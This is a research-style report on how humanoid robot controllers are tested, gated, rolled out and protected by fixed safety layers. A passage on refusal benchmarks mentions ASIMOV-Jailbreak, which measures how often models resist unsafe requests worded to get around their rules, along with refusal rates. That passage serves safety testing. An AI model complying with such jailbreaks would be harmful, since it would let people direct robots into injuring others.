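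The same rule applies to operating hours. To show by trials alone that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, the threshold for performance level d, a maker would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots would have to run the same software version day and night for 125 days to reach that total.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and only if the trials are independent. Suppose a warehouse floor is wet 5% of the time, and the robot falls on 20% of its trips across a wet floor but never on a dry one. It then falls on 1% of all trips. A laboratory that tested only on a dry floor could run 3,000 trials without a fall and calculate an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, because its trials never included the condition that causes the falls. Similarly, lifting the same box from the same spot 300 times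 may amount to only a handful of independent tests.

### The other 4% at Mercedes-Benz

Site trials expose a robot to conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as worn bins, impatient colleagues and a bad network. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that Apollo 2 robots running its new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, had worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needs. They succeeded 96% of the time, and DeepMind describes the trial as a pilot.

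Neither Infobae nor UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports what happened in the 4% of attempts that failed. A robot that failed to pick up a bracket would waste a few seconds. A bracket placed in the wrong slot could end up in the wrong car, a bracket dropped on the floor could trip somebody, and an arm that swung into a worker could break a wrist. All four would count equally as failures, while a robot that brushed past someone's face and then placed its bracket correctly would count as a success.

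The result also depends on what DeepMind counted as one attempt. If it counted single brackets and a tray holds ten, only about two trays in three would be fully correct, since 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66. The reports don't give the number of attempts either. If 48 of 50 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 86%, while 960 of 1,000 would put it at about 95% or above.

UA.News, citing Ars Technica, reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining gap would be difficult. Carolina Parada, the head of robotics, said developers have to choose between a robot that is as accurate as possible at one job and one that can do many. UA.News adds that the model runs on cloud servers, which delays its responses. Tests on a fast connection would therefore not show how the robot behaves when the customer's network is slow.

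Failures also bring people close to the robot. If it makes 500 attempts in a shift, a 4% failure rate means 20 failures, and someone may have to reach into its workspace after each one. The warehouse worker killed by a driverless forklift in 2015 was probably clearing an obstruction of this sort.

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a perspective from Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, Ando proposes that developers publish a standard card with each result. The card would list the number of trials and of human interventions, the set-up effort, the slowest response times, the safety monitor, the fallback behaviour and the conditions the trial left out, and would mark anything unmeasured. To show why this matters, Ando describes a robot that has few reported collisions but depends on an engineer who keeps restarting it. A supervisor who presses the stop button in time can also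 hide a fault.

### Separating success from safety

Peng and colleagues test controllers on simulated household tasks, each with a goal and a safety rule that are scored separately. For example, the robot may have to put a lid on a container before carrying it, or take a cup from a crowded table without knocking anything over. Software checks the rule at every simulated step, using the positions and contacts in the simulator instead of another AI model's judgement. The trial continues if the robot breaks the rule, so it can still complete the task. The team ran more than 23,000 trials of vision-language-action models on 200 tasks and variations of them.

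After further training on safe demonstrations, each model still broke a safety rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful trials. π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rate, at 32.0% and 31.8%, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of its trials and π0.5 in 17.5%. A maker that compared only success rates would have had no reason to choose π0.5 over π0.

A low violation rate can also be misleading. Before the extra training, the models broke no rule in 78% to 83% of trials, but completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of those apparently safe trials, the arm never touched any of the relevant objects. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

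share of trials with a violation = share in which the robot engages with the task × share of those with a violation

For π0.5, the extra training raised engagement from 41% to 84% and cut violations among engaged trials from 54% to 21%. The overall violation rate fell from about 22% to 17.5%. For π0 and a third model, SmolVLA, violations among engaged trials also fell, but the overall rate rose because the models engaged in far more trials. SmolVLA's overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%.

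A care robot that declined half of its requests before an update might attempt nearly all of them afterwards. It could then hurt more people per week even if it handled each request more safely. A release test therefore needs to estimate both the number of violations per attempt and the expected number of attempts.

DeepMind reports one combined measure, safe task completion. According to Infobae, it rose with Gemini Robotics 2.5 by 33% when obstacles were nearby and by 43% when people were. Infobae doesn't give the starting rates, so the 43% increase, if relative, could be from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%.

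### Refusing an instruction that would hurt someone

A humanoid that takes spoken instructions needs some physical common sense. If someone asks it to put a pan of hot oil down beside a toddler, it should refuse or choose another place. If someone asks it to lift a 30-kilogram box when its limit is 23, it should say that it can't. Developers test this mainly on the planner, the top layer of the software.

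The best-known tests are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by using AI models to turn injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into test scenarios. One part tests whether a model understands how dangerous a described situation is, another whether it respects the limits of a particular robot body, and a third whether it notices danger developing in a video.

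According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, each of the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the robot's limits in at least 30% of cases when it had to combine those limits with physics and images. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner that can send commands to a robot refuses unsafe commands, judges whether a task is feasible and asks a person when it is unsure.

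ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November 2026. It tests whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are unsafe requests worded to get around its rules. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions in Gemini Robotics 2.5, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and puts the number of prompts at 1,500. Both sets of figures show a large improvement. They may come from different parts of the test, but neither outlet explains the difference. On 1,500 prompts, Argon's scores would mean roughly 8 or 18 successful jailbreaks.

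A high refusal rate is only useful if the model still obeys harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Tests therefore need pairs of similar instructions, such as handing a knife to a cook and handing the same knife to a child. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, criticise tests that end in a yes-or-no judgement. Their own test measures whether a model understands the hazard and responds safely, using 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that run over longer sequences.

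A correct refusal also does not show how the body will behave when the robot accepts a task. A planner may rightly agree to fetch a cup, but the arm may hit someone on the way. *Inspect Robots* (2026) comes closer to testing decisions and movement together by giving six language models control of a pair of robot arms. It tests them on four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick, and records how often they refuse. Four instructions are enough to demonstrate the method but too few to estimate how often a model would accept an unsafe one.

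The planner can also watch for people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the model halting a humanoid when a person comes near and letting it resume once the person has gone. To test this, engineers have to check whether the model noticed the person and measure how far from them the robot came to a complete stop. *ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because the test doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

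### Looking for rare failures

Random trials find rare failures slowly. An engineer needs about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials. Deliberately making the trials difficult finds such failures faster.

Peng and colleagues change one thing at a time to identify what affects the result. They recolour the object, reword the instruction, move the objects on the table or put the same table in a different room. Choromanski and colleagues also tried spelling mistakes, instructions in another language, and toys placed as distractions. Their video model predicted that the distractions would reduce performance a little, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most, and real trials confirmed this order. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the controller reached for a banana, which it had seen in training. A humanoid in a kitchen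 that made the same error could pick up a knife when asked for an unfamiliar spatula.

Using RoboLab, NVIDIA's researchers found that vague instructions consistently led to failures and that too much detail could also hurt performance. No model they tested completed more than four complex steps in sequence.

For whole-body control, a shove is the equivalent of a badly worded instruction. Feng and colleagues trained an explorer that automates the search for such shoves by pushing a simulated G1 until it is close to falling. Tests should also vary the lighting.

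Changing one condition at a time misses failures that occur only when conditions combine, such as low light and a shiny floor. RoboLab varies many conditions at once and then finds which are most associated with failure. Suppose 5% of all trials fail, the camera is slightly out of place in 20% of trials, and 60% of the failures occur in those trials. The failure rate with a displaced camera is then 0.60 × 5% / 0.20 = 15%, compared with 2.5% in the other trials. The engineers can then retrain the controller with displaced cameras, or make the robot check its cameras before it starts work.

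A search like this cannot measure the failure rate at work. A robot that fails in 40 of 100 deliberately difficult scenes won't necessarily fail 40% of the time, because ordinary work is easier. To estimate the failure rate at work, the maker has to weight the results by how often each difficult condition occurs, which is impossible for conditions the maker hasn't thought of. Developers already know that controllers generalise poorly. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device lists weak performance on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints as known limitations, and humanoids have many joints.

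Makers also have to decide which failures to look for first. A standard method in the car industry ranks them by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Kolhar points out that a catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 1 and 1 ranks the same as a trivial one with 1, 1 and 10. A maker that relied on this ranking alone could spend as much effort on a hard-to-notice scratch as on a fall onto a child.

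### Testing the test

All these results depend on a test harness, the software that sets up each trial, feeds the controller its inputs and calculates the score. Engineers change the harness too, and a fault in it can change the scores without any error message. Huo and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the harness needs its own regression tests, which check that a new version hasn't broken anything that worked in the old one.

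Huo and colleagues found in their own work that average accuracy can hide changes in individual tests. Their harness for V-JEPA 2 split each video into sections and mistakenly included empty, zero-filled sections when it averaged the scores. Correcting this raised the model's accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, so a maker watching only the accuracy would have seen almost no change. But Huo and colleagues had run every test under four settings, which differed in how much of the video the model used, and recorded how many of the four the model got right. That number rose for six of the 506 tests and fell for five, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

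A second, deliberate change to the scoring had a larger effect. It changed the results of 214 of the 506 tests, 114 of them for the worse. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, although the number of correct tests fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because the harness counted only tests with a clear verdict, and their number fell from 470 to 442. In both cases the model and the videos stayed the same.

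Both changes were to one harness for judging videos, with no robot involved, but robot harnesses contain similar choices. Suppose a simulator counts a collision only if contact lasts at least 50 milliseconds, and an engineer raises the threshold to 100 to remove false alarms. The next controller might then appear to hit people less often only because the counting changed. Huo and colleagues recommend recording the harness version as part of the system under test and keeping the result of every test. A maker that changes its harness would also have to run the old controller through the new harness before comparing scores.

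## How is an update compared with the version it replaces, and how is it rolled out?

After testing both the old controller and its candidate replacement, a maker has to decide whether to release the new one, and how fast. A regression is something that an earlier version did correctly and a newer version does worse. A promotion gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a candidate may replace the version in service. Researchers have measured such gates mainly on robot arms, most of them simulated, so their error rates may be quite different for a walking humanoid.

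### When the average improves and the robot gets worse

An update can raise a robot's average success rate across tasks while making it worse at half of them. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Robo-COP, a system in which a language-model planner hands parts of a robot arm's work to a vision-language-action model that is retrained on the arm's own attempts. After 100 practice runs on each of ten simulated tasks, the system succeeded in 73.8% of test runs, compared with 64.8% when the model was frozen. Block sorting, which rose from 6% to 60%, supplied 5.4 of the 9 points of average gain. The retrained system did worse than the frozen one on five tasks. Its success rate fell from 90% to 72% at taking bananas out of a bin and from 90% to 76% at picking out the biggest fruit, so a customer whose robot handles only fruit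 would have been better off without the update.

With 50 test runs per task, some of these changes are probably due to chance. For example, the arm's score for filling an empty bin fell from 90% to 80%, although the system had never retrained its model for that task. A maker therefore needs far more trials to find regressions in individual tasks than to measure the average.

A model that succeeds more often on average can also be more dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical choice between two models for a warehouse robot, each tested in 1,000 trials with people present. Model A succeeds 94% of the time and acts unsafely 12 times. Model B succeeds 91% of the time and acts unsafely twice. With 95% confidence, the true rate of unsafe actions is at most 1.91% for A and 0.60% for B. If the limit is 1%, the gate rejects A despite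 its higher success rate.

Their gate sets a minimum for success and maximums for unsafe actions and delay. It applies them separately to every safety-critical scenario, so a good result in one cannot make up for a bad result in another. One of their examples is a hospital robot that meets a wheelchair user in a crowded corridor at night, on a wet floor. Even 100,000 daytime runs in empty corridors provide no evidence of how the robot would handle that situation.

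### Not worse by more than a margin

An ordinary statistical test asks whether the new version is better. That is the wrong question for an update that fixes a bug or adds a skill, because such a version only has to be as good as the old one at everything else. Nor does failing to find a difference prove that there is none, since a test with ten trials will almost never find one. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. *Multiple testing* (2026) states it in a general form that also covers new drugs. The tester fixes a margin Δ beforehand and compares two hypotheses about the true success rates:

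H₀: new − old ≤ −Δ (the new version is worse by at least the margin)

H₁: new − old > −Δ (it is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin)

The new version passes only if the data rule out H₀.

Suppose both versions truly succeed 95% of the time and the margin is two percentage points. The maker accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that is exactly two points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. The number of trials needed for each version is

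n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance, known as the power of the test. The product 0.95 × 0.05 measures how much a pass-or-fail result varies from trial to trial. At one minute per trial, each version needs about 24 hours of robot time. The new version passes if its measured success rate is no more than about 0.7 percentage points below the old one's.

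With 100 trials per version, the new version would pass only if it scored about three points higher than the old one, and an equally good version would do that only about one time in six. Halving the margin from two points to one quadruples the number of trials needed, to about 5,900 per version.

Testing each scenario separately requires more trials. If a maker runs this test at 80% power in ten scenarios, an update that is as good as the old version in all of them has an 11% chance of passing all ten, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Raising that chance to 90% requires 99% power in each test, which takes about 3,700 trials per version in every scenario.

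The margin also has to suit what is being counted. A fall in success rate from 95% to 93% means 40% more failures, which may be tolerable if the failures are missed grasps. But if a robot hits a person in 0.1% of tasks, a two-point margin would let that rate rise 21-fold. Testing against a margin of 0.1 points, which would still let the rate double, takes about 12,400 trials per version. Makers can run that many in simulation, but simulators have so far predicted safety violations much less well than success.

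Better statistical methods can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two versions. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a test that adapts the number of trials to how close the two versions are, so a clearly worse update needs only a few. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares versions by scoring their progress on a task from 0 to 1. On such a scale, a robot that carries a box to the shelf and drops it there could score higher than one that never picks it up. This is useful for measuring task performance, but the drop may be the worse result for safety.

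### Twelve planted faults

Few teams have tested a gate by deliberately submitting bad versions to it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, using two simulated arms that had to put a peg into a hole. Each of the four runs had 13 rounds of retraining. In three of those rounds, the team replaced the new version with one damaged by adding random noise to its networks' parameters.

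One study compared three release rules. The first released every version. The second, a gate, ran the old and new versions for 30 fresh episodes each and released the new one only if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, stayed within 10% of the old one's. The third, rollback, released every version but restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

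| Release rule in Qin and colleagues' test | Planted faults caught | Average loss of reward when a fault was planted | Cost in other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | None | 14.5% | None |
| Gate before release | 12 of 12 | No measurable loss | Rejected 22.5% of candidates with no planted fault |
| Rollback after release | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | No false alarms |

The gate's perfect score means little, because the team deliberately chose noise that would do more damage than the gate tolerates. The damaged versions lost between 16% and 36% of reward, well above the 10% limit. Even without that choice, catching 12 out of 12 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%.

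The gate rejected no undamaged candidates in two of the four runs, but it rejected 40% and 50% of them in the other two. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training also produces bad versions, but the team had no way to tell. Such a gate could keep half of a maker's updates from reaching customers, including updates that fix a hazard.

Rollback missed none of the three faults in three of the four runs, but missed all three in the other. In that run, the damaged versions lost 13.4%, 9.5% and 6.0% by the detector's own measure, all below its 15% trigger. In later tests with weaker noise, no version that lost less than the trigger set off a rollback. A maker that relies on such a detector accepts any loss below its threshold.

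A gate that compares each candidate only with the version it replaces has a similar weakness. If five updates in a row each score 9% lower than the version before, all five are within the 10% tolerance, but the robot ends up with 62% of its original score. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would reveal the cumulative loss.

Both rules were based only on reward, so a version that finished the task faster by swinging an arm through a worker's space could have passed both. A test that measures only violations can also mislead. In the same study, a safety shield scored almost perfectly on violations but kept the arms from finishing any task.

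### Testing until the answer is yes

A gate also becomes less reliable if engineers don't follow its rules, for example by comparing two versions after every 100 trials and releasing the new one as soon as the difference looks significant. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) simulated 200,000 such comparisons between equally good versions. A standard test with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly promoted the new version 16% of the time, while tests designed for repeated checks did so less than 1% of the time. Those tests detected a real gain of eight points in 61% to 86% of cases, after an average of 700 to 920 trials.

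Choosing the best of many versions causes a related error, because it favors versions that scored well partly by luck. In one of Yu's projects, a version scored 63% over 100 simulated trials and became the one that later versions had to beat, but it scored 56.5% over 1,200 trials. Yu calculates that with 27 rounds of 100 trials, the winner's score will be almost ten points too high on average. A maker should therefore test the winner in new trials before comparing it with the version in service.

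Test results can vary by chance even when the scenes are the same. When Yu reran 100 simulated episodes with the same model and the same random seeds, 22 had a different outcome. If the old version once hit somebody in a scene, a single pass by the new version is therefore weak evidence that it is safer there. A robot that fails in that scene 30% of the time will still pass it 70% of the time.

Gates limit bad releases but do not necessarily pick good ones. In the one series of versions that Yu examined fully, every method that chose by measured score did 5.6 to 10 points worse than taking the last version trained. That series kept improving, which favours the simple rule, and a series that got worse late would probably favour a gate. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from a simulated pushing task. A strict gate admitted no updates, a looser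 one admitted 31.6%, and the robot learned best in separate runs without any gate. Nobody can be hurt in a simulation, but near people, having fewer bad releases may justify slower learning.

### Release in stages

A candidate update that passes its tests has still not run on customers' floors, in their lighting or around their people. Yang and colleagues recommend introducing it in four steps.

In a shadow evaluation, the robot runs the new version on live sensor data while the old version stays in control, and engineers compare what the two versions do. This works well for perception, where engineers can check whether the new version detects every worker that the old one does, but badly for walking. If the new version took steps two centimetres longer, the robot would be 20 centimetres further on after ten steps, but the sensor data would still come from where the old version had put it.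 Running both versions on one computer can also slow them down, so the robot needs spare computing power.

In a canary release, engineers then install the new version on a few robots, or limit it to certain conditions, and monitor it. They compare it with the old version on success, unsafe actions, delay, human interventions and energy use in every scenario. The comparison is fairest if other robots at the same sites keep running the old version. Otherwise, the effects of a busy week or wet weather could be mistaken for effects of the update. The maker promotes the new version to the rest of the fleet or rolls it back automatically, according to thresholds set before the canary release began.

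Setting the thresholds beforehand matters because a maker that has already promised customers a new feature will find reasons to excuse a bad result. *RegenHarness* (2026) builds this rule into the software that manages a robot's planning model. Each proposed change is recorded with the component affected, the failures that prompted it, its intended effect and the version to return to. It must improve a target named in advance, do no worse than the current version on a fixed set of checks, and be explicitly authorised. These checks include difficult cases such as an interrupted job or two tasks that need the same resource.

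Staged release delays safety fixes, so a maker can send a restriction first. For example, if it learns of a dangerous fault in how a robot carries objects, it could lower the speed limit or disable carrying within hours, then put the retrained controller through the normal stages. The restriction still needs a quick test, because a robot that walks more slowly also balances differently.

### A delay that the success rate does not show

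Yang and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical update to the camera firmware of a mobile robot. After the update, the robot still completes 96% of its tasks, but the 99th percentile of its reaction delay rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds, above the limit of 100. The delay now exceeds 128 milliseconds in 1% of control cycles, or about once every ten seconds at ten cycles a second.

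If a person walking at 1.6 metres a second and a robot moving at 1 metre a second are heading towards each other, the gap closes by an extra 15 centimetres during the 56-millisecond delay. A robot that used to stop just short of the person could now hit them. Few tasks include such an encounter, so the success rate hardly changes.

The paper advises acting on the delay without waiting for a collision or a drop in success. The robot should restrict its movements or switch to its safety controller. The maker should stop the rollout, save the sensor and timing logs, and restore the last approved combination of firmware, model and calibration together. Restoring only the firmware could leave the robot with calibration data for the new version.

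A 99th-percentile delay within the limit does not guarantee that every cycle is on time, because one cycle in a hundred may exceed that percentile by any amount. If safety depends on a strict deadline, the robot needs a separate mechanism that acts in time when the main controller is late.

Two controllers that perform equally well without added network delay can perform differently with it. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) compared two controllers in a small test on a real robot arm, which had to put a toy bear into a box, with ten trials per condition. With no added delay, both succeeded every time when the target stayed still and nine times when it moved. With 400 milliseconds of added delay, one still succeeded nine times in each condition, while the other succeeded six times with a still target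 and three times with a moving one. With a full second of added delay, the weaker controller failed every time.

### What ten canary robots cannot show

A canary release can measure ordinary performance quickly, but it takes much longer to show that harm is rare. Ten robots that each do 500 tasks a day complete 5,000 tasks a day in total. If they run around the clock and the tasks are independent, they reach the 1,470 trials of the earlier example in about seven hours. By the bound for clean trials, showing that harm occurs less than once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tasks without harm, or 60 days.

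Few makers would wait that long. If the new version harms someone once in 100,000 tasks, a three-day canary covering 15,000 tasks has about a 14% chance of showing at least one case. After release to 1,000 robots, the same fault would cause five cases a day.

Supervision also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because nobody learns what a canary robot would have done if a person had not stopped it. Yang and colleagues give the example of 500 runs with no harm, 12 of which ended when somebody intervened. Without the interventions, between zero and 2.4% of the runs could have ended in harm. Cautiously counting all 12 as harmful puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harm at 3.9%. A maker that ignored the interventions would report a bound of about 0.6%.

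The choice of sites also affects the estimate from a canary release. In another of their examples, a fleet succeeds 88% of the time at one site, 86% at a second and 72% at a third. A canary at the two better sites would give an estimate of 87%, while the rate across all three is 82%. Customers who volunteer for early versions probably have better-kept floors and more patient staff than other customers.

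Monitoring therefore has to continue after promotion. Yang and colleagues suggest recording whether each measurement is within its limit and by how much. In their example, the upper bound on unsafe actions rises from 0.61% at release to 0.85% later, and the delay rises from 60 to 88 milliseconds. Both are still within their limits of 1% and 100 milliseconds, but with much less room for further decline.

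Rollback is the remedy when monitoring finds a problem, but it restores only the software. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that it cannot undo a crushed object or a damaged gripper. It cannot undo a broken wrist either. The old version may also no longer suit the robot's surroundings. For example, if a warehouse has rearranged its shelves since the update, the restored version has never operated in the new layout.

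### Robots that learn at work

Some makers want fleets to improve continuously from their own work, which would make updates far more frequent. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), from the Chinese maker AgiBot, describes such a system. AgiBot's two-armed G1 robots (unrelated to Unitree's G1) practise jobs such as brewing tea, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Each robot uploads its attempts, including failures and moments when a person stepped in. A central program trains one shared model on all the attempts and periodically sends the updated model back to the fleet.

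AgiBot reports higher success rates and shorter working times, especially on tasks that last several minutes. Its post does not describe a test that an update must pass before release, a staged release or a way to return to the previous version. The post is about AgiBot's learning method, so the robots may well have safeguards that it leaves out.

Frequent updates leave little time to gather evidence about any one version. Suppose 100 robots each do 500 tasks a day and receive a new model every night. Each version completes 50,000 tasks, and a day without harm shows only that the rate of harm is probably below 1 in 17,000 tasks. That evidence counts toward the next version only if the maker can argue that the two are similar enough. Updates also spread a flaw learned from one customer's robots to every other customer's robots.

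Robo-COP shows how a robot could check a candidate while it works. After retraining, the arm tries the new model on real tasks for up to 25 episodes and keeps the old one as a backup. If the new model fails to grasp a cup, the planner can call the old model or a scripted movement. The system then scores the new model on each skill, because a task that the backup rescued would make the new model look better than it is. To replace the old model, the new one has to meet several conditions:

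- Overall task success is no more than ten points below the old model's.
- Skills learned in earlier updates are no more than ten points worse.
- A language model that reviews the records agrees that the skills targeted by the retraining work.

The system rejected 5 of 12 candidates in simulation. A comparison version that retrained on a fixed schedule and installed every result unchecked averaged 65.8%, only one point above the frozen model. On a real arm, the system rejected one of two candidates. The one it accepted raised success on its task from 35% to 70% (7 to 14 of 20 test runs). On a third real task, the system had decided not to retrain. When the researchers forced it to retrain and installed the result unchecked, success fell from 40% to 20%.

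The per-skill check can miss a large drop in reliability. It requires only five attempts per skill, so the measured success rate moves in steps of 20 points. A skill whose true success rate has fallen from 90% to 60% still has about a one-in-three chance of passing. The check also counts an attempt as finished once the arm stops moving, and relies on the reviewing language model to judge whether the targeted skills succeeded.

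The backup is more limited for a humanoid than for a table-top arm, which can wait for the old model to take over after a failed grasp. A walking robot can change controllers in mid-stride only if the old balance controller can recover from the robot's current state, and that may no longer be possible once the new version has started to fail. The backup also cannot prevent the new version from hitting someone before the switch.

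After a candidate is rejected, other parts of the software can still hold information about it. Robo-COP's planner keeps notes, such as advice to avoid the model for grasping because it kept dropping things. Notes about a rejected candidate would mislead the planner about the old model, so the system marks the notes as unverified after every decision on a candidate. A maker that rolls back a humanoid's controller would similarly have to check what the planner learned while the faulty version was running.

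Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, propose a sequence of checks for humanoids that learn after they enter service, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. An update must not change the robot too much in one step, must pass a test in a learned model of the world, must keep a protected set of safety-critical skills, and must match what the operator wants. They write that existing systems do not explicitly enforce the protection of safety-critical skills. Robo-COP comes close, but it protects task skills such as grasping and tolerates a ten-point loss. On a humanoid, the protected set would have to include stopping, kneeling and noticing people, with little or no tolerance for loss.

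### When a robot may install an update

Nguyen and colleagues keep the robot's software fixed while it acts and apply updates only in a slower outer loop that runs over hours to months. A robot that followed this rule would never switch versions halfway through a step or a lift.

A sensible time to install an update on a humanoid is when it is seated or held in a dock, its hands are empty, nobody is within reach and it has enough charge to finish the installation. Digit's charging break at Schaeffler's plant meets these conditions. A care robot has no obvious time for updates because a resident may call at any hour, so the home would need a second robot or a member of staff to cover during the installation.

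If the power fails during installation, the robot should start up with the complete old version, not a mixture of old and new, so it needs to store both. After installation, it can check its joints and cameras against their calibration and make its first movements slowly in an empty area. Updating robots in groups prevents one faulty file from stopping the whole fleet at once, but until every group is updated, neighbouring robots may behave differently. For example, a worker who has learned that the robots stop two metres away needs to know which ones now stop at one and a half metres.

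*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that manages such changes on a robot arm. Each upgrade changes one skill and passes through eight states. Some are provisional, including the canary stage, when the new version is active but still on trial. If the canary fails, the system restores the earlier version. It records every upgrade, refusal and rollback in an append-only log, along with both version numbers and the reason.

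### What makers disclose

There is little public information about how humanoid makers release updates. AgiBot explains its learning algorithm in detail but not how many trials a version goes through before the fleet receives it, or what would make the company withdraw it. Makers have some reason to say little, because people could ask why a published threshold isn't stricter.

Yang and colleagues recommend attaching a release record to every version, listing the results for each scenario, the exact model and training data, the intended hardware, and the decision on each threshold. Someone buying a robot such as 1X's NEO could ask for a summary covering how much worse a new version may be than the old one, how many robots get it first and for how long, what triggers a rollback, and whether the owner can postpone an installation.

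So far, researchers have disclosed more of these details than robot makers have. Qin and colleagues reported the run in which their rollback missed every fault, and Yu reported that a simple rule outperformed the gate.

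## Can a fixed safety layer protect people whichever version is running?

Tests, gates and staged releases all leave some chance that a faulty version will reach people. Engineers can limit the harm it does by placing a small, verified layer between the learned controller and the motors, and leaving that layer unchanged when they replace the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case for this design. The layer needs only the robot's current state and the controller's requested command, so the proof that the layer is safe does not depend on how the controller works. The proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and it stays valid when the controller changes. A maker could then update its robots every week, and a bad update might make them clumsy but not dangerous.

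The main example has a human pilot in place of the learned controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed no information about the pilot, and would have done the same for an autopilot or a neural network.

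### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered this approach under the name Simplex. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), he explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast program that nobody can verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not alter its contents, check whether the result is in order, and set a timer. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever fast program is used, including versions not yet written.

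There may be no way to tell whether a robot's movement is the right one, but the Simplex architecture only requires checking whether the robot could still recover after making it. A monitor tracks the robot's state, and if the next command would lead to a state that a simple, trusted controller could not handle, that controller takes over. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs complex normal flight software with a backup based on control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

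Not touching anyone at this moment is not enough to make a state safe. A robot that walks at 1 metre a second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop:

stopping distance = v² / (2 × braking) = 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5 metres

If the robot is 40 centimetres from a person, no controller can still prevent the collision, so the monitor has to act while it is more than half a metre away.

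*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller does not have to do the learned controller's job. On a humanoid, it could be a fallback controller that only makes the robot stand still or kneel. Sha's three conditions for relying on it are that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it, that it runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. An update that slowed the computer the two controllers share could make the trusted controller run late without changing its code.

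The main weakness of Simplex is that engineers have to know which states the trusted controller can recover from. If they underestimate this region, the trusted controller takes over too often and the robot gets little done. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce the problem for wheeled robots by using several trusted controllers and computing the safe region for the current conditions while the robot drives. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. A walking humanoid has far more joints, and the stoppability monitors built for the G1 estimate the region with neural networks, so the decision to switch would also depend on a learned component.

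### The safety filter

A safety filter corrects the requested command instead of handing control to another controller. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the command closest to the requested one, such that dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α (alpha) sets how fast the robot may approach the limit. When h is large, the condition hardly restricts the robot. As h shrinks, the maximum approach speed falls, and at h = 0 the robot may not come any closer.

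For example, let h be the distance between the robot's hand and a person, minus a margin of 0.2 metres, and let α be 2 per second. When the hand is 0.5 metres away, h is 0.3 and dh/dt must be at least −0.6. If the person stands still, the hand can approach at no more than 0.6 metres a second. If the controller requests 1 metre a second, the filter reduces it to 0.6 and does not change any sideways movement. When the hand is 0.3 metres away, the limit is 0.2 metres a second. A hand that starts 0.5 metres away and always moves at the limit is 0.24 metres away after one second, and in theory never crosses the margin.

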